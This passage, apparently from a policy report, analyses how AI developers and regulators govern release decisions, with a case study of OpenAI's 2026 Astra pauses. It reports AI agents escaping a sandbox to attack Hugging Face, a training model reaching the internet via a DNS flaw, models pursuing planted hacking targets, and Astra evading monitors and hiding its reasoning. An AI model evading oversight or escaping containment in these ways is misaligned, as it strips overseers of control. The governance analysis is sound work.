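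People who have studied the Trust disagree, partly on legal grounds, about how far it constrains Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must consider the public interest as well as profit. In a comment on the 2023 post, one reader argued that the directors could dismiss the chief executive even if they openly expected this to cost shareholders a great deal. The reader thought the directors would win in court if they had used a reasonable process to weigh the public interest against profit. But the reader doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, after reading an article in which Anthropic's general counsel seemed to take a narrower view of the directors' freedom.

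A more serious doubt is that, under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued that outsiders could not judge the Trust's strength while the company kept the exact rules private. The trustees would have to be careful about opposing large investors if two or three of them could form the necessary majority, but would be fairly secure if it required nearly every shareholder.

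Employees and customers may also limit the board. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Trustees who tried to stop an important launch through the board could face similar pressure.

In April, with version 3.2, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust two powers that don't depend on the board. The trustees can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. A review cannot block a release, but the reviewers get a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements with it. For trustees who suspect that the executives have underestimated a risk, demanding a review is probably more useful than threatening to replace a director, because they can do it quickly and without winning a board vote.

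### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared ways of dividing the power to approve projects among reviewers who sometimes misjudge them. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the reviewers at every level approve it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz later added committees, in which a project needs a certain number of votes.

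The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose each reviewer clears a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often real review bodies make mistakes. If two reviewers judge independently and both must agree, they clear a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one approval is enough, a model is blocked only when both reject it, so the probability of clearing it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 for a safe model and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 for an unsafe one.

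Under majority rule with three reviewers, a model is approved if exactly two or all three approve it. The probability of approval is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972 for a safe model and 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104 for an unsafe one. The last two columns show the results of each rule for 100 models, 90 safe and 10 unsafe.

| Rule | Chance of clearing a safe model | Chance of clearing an unsafe model | Safe models cleared, of 90 | Unsafe models cleared, of 10 |
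|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 81 | 2 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 0.81 | 0.04 | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| Two reviewers, either is enough | 0.99 | 0.36 | 89.1 | 3.6 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 87.5 | 1 |

A majority of three clears fewer unsafe models than a single reviewer and holds back fewer safe ones. Two reviewers who must agree clear 0.64 fewer unsafe models than a majority of three, but they also hold back about 14.6 more safe ones. Their rule is therefore better only if releasing an unsafe model does at least 23 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. The ratio is probably lower than that for a chatbot that is occasionally rude, but it seems higher for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, particularly since most models that a reviewer holds back come out a few months later.

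These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If their errors coincide completely, they always reach the same verdict, so every rule in the table gives 0.9 and 0.2, and adding reviewers doesn't help. If two reviewers who must agree share the same error half the time and judge independently otherwise, they clear an unsafe model with probability 0.12, three times the figure for full independence.

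Reviewers at an AI company are likely to make the same mistakes because they usually read the same report, based on the same tests. If the testers fail to notice that a model can find security flaws, the advisory group, the chief executive and the board will probably all miss it too. An outside assessor who runs separate tests would therefore add more protection than another executive who reads the same report.

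### Advice that a chief executive may reject

Suppose, in the same model, that an advisory group and a chief executive judge independently and are each as reliable as the reviewers above. The chief executive can formally accept or reject any recommendation, so the value of a recommendation depends on how the chief executive uses that freedom.

| What the chief executive does | Chance of releasing a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe model |
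|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ignores the advice and decides alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Accepts every objection and checks every approval | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Accepts every approval and overrides objections that seem mistaken | 0.99 | 0.36 |

OpenAI's rules allow all four. The arrangement is a hierarchy if the chief executive treats the SAG's objections as final and its approvals as provisional. It is a polyarchy if one favourable opinion is enough, whether the group's or the chief executive's, and it then releases nine times as many unsafe models as the hierarchy. An outsider can't tell from the framework which of these OpenAI has. That would require a record of how often the leadership overrode the group, and in which direction, which the company doesn't publish.

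If a chief executive overrode one in ten of the advisory group's objections at random, the chance that an unsafe model is released would rise from 0.2 to 0.28, while the chance that a safe one is released would rise only from 0.9 to 0.91. He might still be tempted to override the group, because after seeing several harmless products held up he might reasonably conclude that it was too cautious. In the example with 100 models, the group would object to nine safe models and eight unsafe ones, so more than half of its objections would be false alarms, even though it is right about most models.

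The SAG's advice is more valuable than the table suggests, provided that the chief executive takes the time to understand it, because the group does more than vote. It gives reasons, which may help him judge better than he could alone, even when he decides against the group. It can also suggest safeguards that make an unsafe model safe, so an objection need not lead to a cancelled launch or an override.

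A board that can reverse decisions adds another reviewer, but only for the cases it examines. Suppose the chief executive overrides objections that seem mistaken, and the SSC is as reliable as the other reviewers and independent of them. If the SSC checked every approval, the chance of releasing an unsafe model would fall from 0.36 to 0.072. If it checked half of them, the chance would be 0.216, slightly higher than with one reviewer acting alone. The company's leaders brief the SSC on the tests, so its errors will probably overlap with theirs, which would reduce the benefit further.

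Anthropic's usual procedure resembles a hierarchy of two, while its special procedure for marginal risk requires four approvals. If the four approvers decided independently, they would clear an unsafe model with probability 0.0016 and a safe one with probability 0.66. Holding back about a third of safe models would be a serious drawback for routine launches, but Anthropic reserves this procedure for cases in which it relies heavily on the risks that others create. The real figures would be less extreme, because the four approvers read the same report and the Trust appoints some of the directors.

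Extra approvals can also make each reviewer less careful. Someone who knows that three other people will check a report may read only the summary. If two reviewers must both approve a model, and each becomes careless enough to clear an unsafe one with probability 0.45, both will clear it with probability 0.2025, slightly worse than one careful reviewer.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. The arithmetic gives some support for limiting the extra step to these models. When 10 models in 100 are unsafe, adding a second reviewer who must also agree holds back another 8.1 safe models and 1.6 unsafe ones. If half of the most capable models were unsafe, the second reviewer would hold back another 4.5 safe models and 8 unsafe ones per 100.

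## How conditions on development and release are set

A review body can approve or reject a model, but it usually seems to approve it with conditions, which are requirements a company must meet before the model's development or release can go ahead or continue. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) can attach stipulations to a recommendation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends stronger safeguards or a different kind of release when it finds the safeguards too weak. In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with too much remaining risk "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented".

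Companies have good reasons to prefer approving a model with conditions to rejecting it. By the time of a review, they have usually spent a great deal on training the model, and most of its uses are harmless. If a company worries that strangers will use the model to break into computer networks, it can limit the hacking abilities to a few vetted customers and sell everything else widely. The weakness of this approach is that a company employee normally checks whether the conditions have been met.

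Safety frameworks also set conditions for stopping development and deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, notes that each company said when it would do so because its safeguards could not manage the risks.

### Kinds of condition

The simplest condition is more testing. Before OpenAI let its employees use its model Astra widely as a coding agent, it ran "blocking" alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The term "blocking" implies that a bad result would have stopped the wider use. Such a test is most convincing if the company sets the pass mark before it sees the results.

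Other conditions require technical safeguards. The watermarking tool SynthID, which Google DeepMind says its council helped to prompt, is an example that predates capability thresholds. The company has not said whether the RSC ever made watermarking a condition of releasing a particular model, so the case shows only that the council's work can lead to a new safeguard. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests even when users write prompts, called "jailbreaks", to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

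A company may also have to protect the model's weights better. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, and tightened the rules on who could use them. Weights need protection before release as well as after, since a thief can steal a partly trained model.

Limited or staged access lets a company release a model while keeping its most dangerous abilities from most users. OpenAI did this for Astra through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people and organisations doing authorised defensive cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved building a working demonstration of an attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. Almost all the protection on this kind of task therefore depends on OpenAI choosing the right customers and on those customers keeping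 their accounts secure.

Monitoring after release is a condition the company has to keep meeting. OpenAI runs a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, and that can pause or end a task if the model seems to be doing something the user did not ask for. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes, because it runs alongside Astra rather than approving each step first. The system also can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API, because nothing in them links them into one conversation.

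Limits on internal use apply before release and sometimes continue after it. OpenAI began with a restricted internal deployment of Astra before making it more widely available to staff. In November 2026 it went further, saying that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access.

### From capability threshold to condition

Reviewers use capability thresholds to determine which conditions apply. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must also meet that standard during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

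OpenAI sets different conditions in each of its three areas of risk:

| Area | Conditions at High | Condition at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security good enough for this level |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
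| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same halt |

Cybersecurity has an extra condition because a model that is good at hacking might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which the company relies on to control every other risk. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. That triggers only a security requirement, though OpenAI also describes this level as a warning to prepare for Critical.

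A model can be rated at different levels in different areas. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for self-improvement. The biological rating was precautionary but still brought in the full set of High safeguards. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those might have become too easy to be informative and said laboratory studies might still change the conclusion.

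The Critical rule is stricter but less complete. It requires OpenAI to halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that these must sufficiently minimise the risk during development. All of OpenAI's published examples of safeguards and of ways to test them are for the High level. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and that update would have been the natural time to add examples for the Critical level.

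When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, the resulting conditions apply mainly before release or high-risk internal use. The company can keep training the model if it judges the weights secure enough. If a Gemini model acquired Astra's hacking ability during training, version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework would not require a halt like OpenAI's, although the company could still choose one.

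Google DeepMind plans to act slightly earlier, when a model reaches an alert threshold and staff draw up a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of companies' policies, quotes a passage under which "appropriate" bodies would approve the plan, such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Since a response plan consists mainly of safeguards, this is the clearest published sign that the RSC can set conditions under the framework as well as recommend them. However, the "and/or" means that a plan might be approved without the RSC, and version 3.1 of the framework no longer names any of the three bodies.

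### Who judges a condition, and what reopens it

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and then the leadership judge the safeguards for a particular release, so safeguards that are adequate for a release to 50 vetted companies might not be adequate for a public one.

OpenAI gives examples of acceptable evidence that safeguards work. For monitoring, staff can report how many harmful requests it caught in tests and how quickly a human responded. To check a safeguard against the model itself, a tester might pretend to be a hostile agent and see whether the monitors notice.

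A condition can be harder to judge during training, when the model keeps changing and may do something dangerous within hours. In August 2026 OpenAI set a rule for this situation, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which seems right when nobody yet knows what the model is doing. Research staff also help judge alarms about their own runs, together with the safety and security teams.

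Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested this arrangement by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI designed the system after studying this attack, so detecting it is weaker evidence that the system works than detecting a new attack would be.

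A developer may reconsider a condition for several reasons. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, for instance because someone discovers a new jailbreak. A new way of using the model can also make an earlier assessment outdated. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day without supervision has more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a question and stops.

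Users also have a small part in this. When the monitoring system pauses Astra in some of OpenAI's products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to let the task resume. Users can often tell whether an unexpected action was harmless, but a user waiting for the task to finish also has a reason to let it resume without much scrutiny.

### GPT-6 Astra, July to September 2026

The delays to Astra began with a July incident that did not involve it, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed its other research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.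 OpenAI did not say in its later announcements when the pause began.

On 6 August, after several days of striking results from internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

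Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to the article, a White House official said the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

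The pause was partial, since OpenAI could keep working on Astra wherever the new controls were in place. That may fit the 2025 framework, because the rule is to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had not yet formally rated the model Critical. A stricter reading would be that once OpenAI could not rule out Critical, it should have stopped all development until it had published what a Critical model requires.

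On 18 August OpenAI reported that the two-week pause was over, but that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff were using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards before going ahead. Many jobs involving Astra also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

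Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns for the first time. She presented the Critical rating as settled, although OpenAI's announcement that day said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. She doubted that outsiders could judge whether the new protections were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July attack. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

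According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The update OpenAI had expected to make before reaching Critical was therefore still unfinished when it had its first model that might be Critical.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. The run was for future versions of Astra, and the company had not yet announced the existing model's rating. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

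OpenAI gave Astra the Critical designation four days later, on 1 September. In one of the tests behind the decision, Astra looked for unknown flaws in a web browser while experts supervised but gave no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack, though on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of the 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the Critical rating even though it could have used that finding to argue for a lower one.

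On the same day, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It said that Critical models need protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To test for unauthorised actions, its staff gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none.

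The release began on 3 September, with advanced cybersecurity work restricted as described above. Six days later OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the planted-target test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The qualification was fair, but OpenAI added it after the tests had helped to justify the launch.

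OpenAI relied on monitoring both in training and after release, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes out, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI points out that it had asked for evasion in most of these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Because Astra seemed better behaved but was harder to monitor, OpenAI's case for releasing it depended more on the good behaviour being real.

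### What the SAG and the SSC did

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) took part in the decision to release Astra. The system card includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the full report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card does not quote the recommendation. The group presumably favoured the release, but it may have asked for changes first.

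The SAG's role in the earlier decisions is unknown. In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI attributed the conclusions and the pauses to "we", and named neither the SAG nor the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SAG was responsible for judging whether Astra had crossed a threshold, so it probably saw the evidence behind the designation. It is harder to guess whether the group had any say in restarting the large run on 28 August, because the 2025 framework mostly describes its work on deployments.

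OpenAI's leaders had promised to brief the SSC on safety tests for major releases, so it should at least have heard about Astra's launch. The committee can hold a release until safety concerns are addressed, which in effect lets it set conditions. OpenAI has not said whether the committee set any for Astra.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI can also lower its requirements under the clause on rival models described earlier, but it must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection.

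OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the overall risk whatever OpenAI does. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one chatbot, strict refusals by another will frustrate legitimate researchers and stop few attackers. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

If two companies both followed that requirement, neither could use the other as an excuse to drop below the other's level. It gives much less protection against a third company that accepts no such rule, because the least careful developer would again set the minimum. The rule that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk is also hard to apply. A second dangerous model might add little risk while the first is available, but a lot if the first developer later fixes or withdraws its model.

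The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions the clause alongside reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The clause did not cause the shorter reviews, but both suggest that OpenAI is under pressure to release quickly. That pressure might lead it to believe too readily that a rival's model has made OpenAI's precautions pointless.

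The SAG also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a particular release without formally changing the requirements, and OpenAI might conclude that it had nothing to announce. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented OpenAI's revision as a tightening, with "stronger requirements" for what it means to minimise risk sufficiently. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, objected to the removal of the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI said it removed them because they played no part in its actual work. The reviewer accepted that they might not have triggered anything, but thought they helped people to see how dangerous a model was and how fast that was changing. With only High and Critical left, a model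 just short of High is classified the same way as a harmless one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic loosened a condition on development by dropping its pledge to pause. According to Axios's report on Astra, the pledge had covered the training of powerful models that outgrew the company's safeguards. Semafor reported at the time of the change that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

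Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is similar to OpenAI's. If a competitor is a month behind and does not stop, a pause by Anthropic delays the dangerous capability by only about a month, and a less careful company may then be the first to have it. If Anthropic had a year's lead, it could use some of that time to work on safeguards and still be ahead. A pause also costs money that Anthropic might have spent on safety research.

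Critics can answer that a pledge to stop matters most when a company has most to lose by stopping. A company far ahead of its rivals can wait more safely, so the new version removes the promise where commercial pressure is strongest. Every company in a close race could also make the same argument, and then none would pause, although all of them might prefer that everyone did. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Anthropic has a significant lead, because laboratories keep their best models private for months.

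The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI, which kept a written rule to halt, slowed down and complained that this put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic, which no longer had such a rule, still delayed pretraining new models by six weeks. A company can evidently pause without a pledge, but outsiders then cannot say in advance when it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development, InfoCom reports. A law could apply to all competitors at once, which would remove the main objection to pausing alone.

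### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed an additional condition on development, that developers document safety before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a form of argument that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's proposal focuses more specifically on reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises long tasks with tools, often by running code. The model can therefore do damage during this stage, before anyone has decided to release it.

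A case for continuing a run might start with the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence could be that the model runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine on a cluster with no outside connection, and that OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out and failed. The next part of the case would be that, if the claim is wrong, monitors would detect the escape and staff would stop the run.

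Also in September, an incident tested such an argument. During a training run, a model exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The first claim in the imagined case would have been false, but the second held up reasonably well. Under a strict rule, OpenAI would have to correct the case before continuing the run, even though no serious harm followed.

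OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. Full safety cases remained a goal, because engineers cannot predict how a model will behave at each new level of ability the way they can predict an aircraft's behaviour. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. It may have made quick progress, or it may be using the term for documents that fall short of the standard it described in September. Readers cannot tell which without seeing one of the cases. It would also help to know who can reject a case, since a team that writes the argument for continuing its own run has an interest in finding it convincing.

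Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. According to InfoCom, companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits. For the first limit, it proposes to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

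## What laws and public agreements require

The companies wrote most of the rules described so far and can rewrite them, but governments have begun to add their own. The European Union has a *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), dated 2025, and California has a transparency law, *SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

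As far as is known, none of these requires a review body that can stop a release. The clearest such requirement is in the terms that two state attorneys general obtained from OpenAI in 2025, which apply only to OpenAI.

| Instrument | Must a review body exist? | Must it be independent? | Must it be able to stop a release? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, yes | The overseeing body, yes; the executives who manage the risk, no | No, but the company must find the risk acceptable | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
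| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must describe its internal governance | No | No | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No known requirement | The auditor, yes | No known requirement | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Yes, an internal team and a board committee | The board committee and the auditor, yes | No | An auditor the company chooses |
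| Pledges on embedded evaluators | No | The evaluators come from outside | No | The evaluators, within agreed limits |

### The European code

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the Code of Practice or by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, but Meta declined.

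Signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code divides this into four jobs and describes an acceptable way to assign each one:

- **Oversight** means supervising the company's whole system for assessing and reducing risk. A committee of the board does this, or another independent body such as a council.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It falls to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
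- **Support and monitoring** means helping those executives and checking on them, which includes carrying out risk assessments. At least one other executive does this, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means telling the overseeing body whether the system is adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with a team and some outside help.

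A company that adopts all four arrangements, where they suit its risks, counts as meeting this part of the Code. It can choose another structure but would probably have to defend the choice if the AI Office asked.

The rule for support and monitoring is the most demanding because it requires the person who checks the risk to be separate from the people who want the model finished. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's last known Responsible Scaling Officer, is also its chief science officer. If he still holds both jobs, he fits the description of an owner better than that of a monitor, and Anthropic would need to give the monitoring to someone else or change its structure. Helen King's job as vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind looks closer to the monitoring role.

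It is less clear whether a council of senior leaders like the RSC could provide the oversight. The Code defines independence for outside evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It does not define independence for an internal council, so a company has some room to call its own council independent.

The board must also monitor whether the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety testers often need the same chips that researchers want for training. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee risk under the Code, may find it hard to insist on more computing time for testers if managers at the parent company allocate the chips.

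Signatories also promise a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include staff being able to challenge decisions, staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and companies not retaliating against people who take well-founded warnings to the authorities. A company could lack one of these signs without breaking its promise.

### What the AI Office learns about a decision

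Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed with the model's development, release or use. It must also state whether outside advice informed the decision and how any independent evaluators contributed.

The AI Office could therefore learn how Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reached a decision, or whether the RSC took part, while the public still doesn't know. The company can remove material from the AI Office's copy only when national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, which must cover the risks and safeguards but need not explain how the company decided.

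A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version without delay, including the reasons for going ahead. The AI Office can also ask a company for records of its key decisions about risk. If the RSC and the forum disagreed about a model, those records would be the most likely place to learn of it.

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and reports the result. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion, which should give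 its directors a reason to take the internal process seriously.

### California's duty to describe

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. These developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

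The framework must cover internal governance, as the law firm ZwillGen notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. The developer must describe the practices that ensure staff carry out its safety processes, and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

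If a company published a framework under which the chief executive decides on every release after talking to the head of product, it might well satisfy California's duty to describe internal governance. The framework would fit the European code poorly, because nobody independent would oversee the decision and nobody outside research and product would check the risk.

A California developer must also follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a published process harder to ignore, but it also gives a company a reason to promise little. A company that promises review by five named experts could break that promise if one of them is ill, so it may prefer to say that "appropriate" leaders will review the model, a commitment that is almost impossible to violate.

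Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, less than four months after California's law took effect. The timing suggests that the law prompted the addition, though Google hasn't confirmed this. The section is the single paragraph that the GovAI writer criticised for leaving out who can block a deployment. If that paragraph satisfies California's requirement, companies can comply while disclosing very little about how they make release decisions.

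Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance. It found only partial or vague alignment, and questioned whether a law built on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. A mediocre score was likely, because the principles come from a framework much broader than the law. The doubt about disclosure is harder to dismiss, because a company can accurately disclose a weak process.

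### Protection for staff who report dangers

The law's whistleblower protections may do more for internal review than its publication rules. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many people who write reports for a review body. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They are also protected if they report what they have good reason to think is a violation of this law.

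Large developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made a report each month on the investigation, and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A tester at OpenAI who believed the chief executive had wrongly overridden the Safety Advisory Group could therefore get the concern to directors without going through him.

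This route has limits. A tester who thinks a model needed two more weeks of testing might not be able to identify a specific danger, and a quarterly report could reach the directors long after a launch. An engineer on a product team may not be in the protected group. Employees who are dismissed might have to go to court and show that their complaint contributed to the decision. Staff who have watched colleagues leave in disputed circumstances, as at OpenAI in October 2026, may not want to rely on that.

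California also requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give the state information about internal deployment that customers and the press lack, but the office cannot approve or refuse that deployment.

### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A dedicated office could build more expertise than an attorney general who handles every kind of case, if the state can hire people who understand the models.

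Illinois's audits could add a regular check by someone outside the company, which California's law mostly lacks. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that carefully follows a weak framework would pass. Auditors who could also judge whether the framework was adequate would be more useful, but they would need some standard to judge it by.

### The White House Accord

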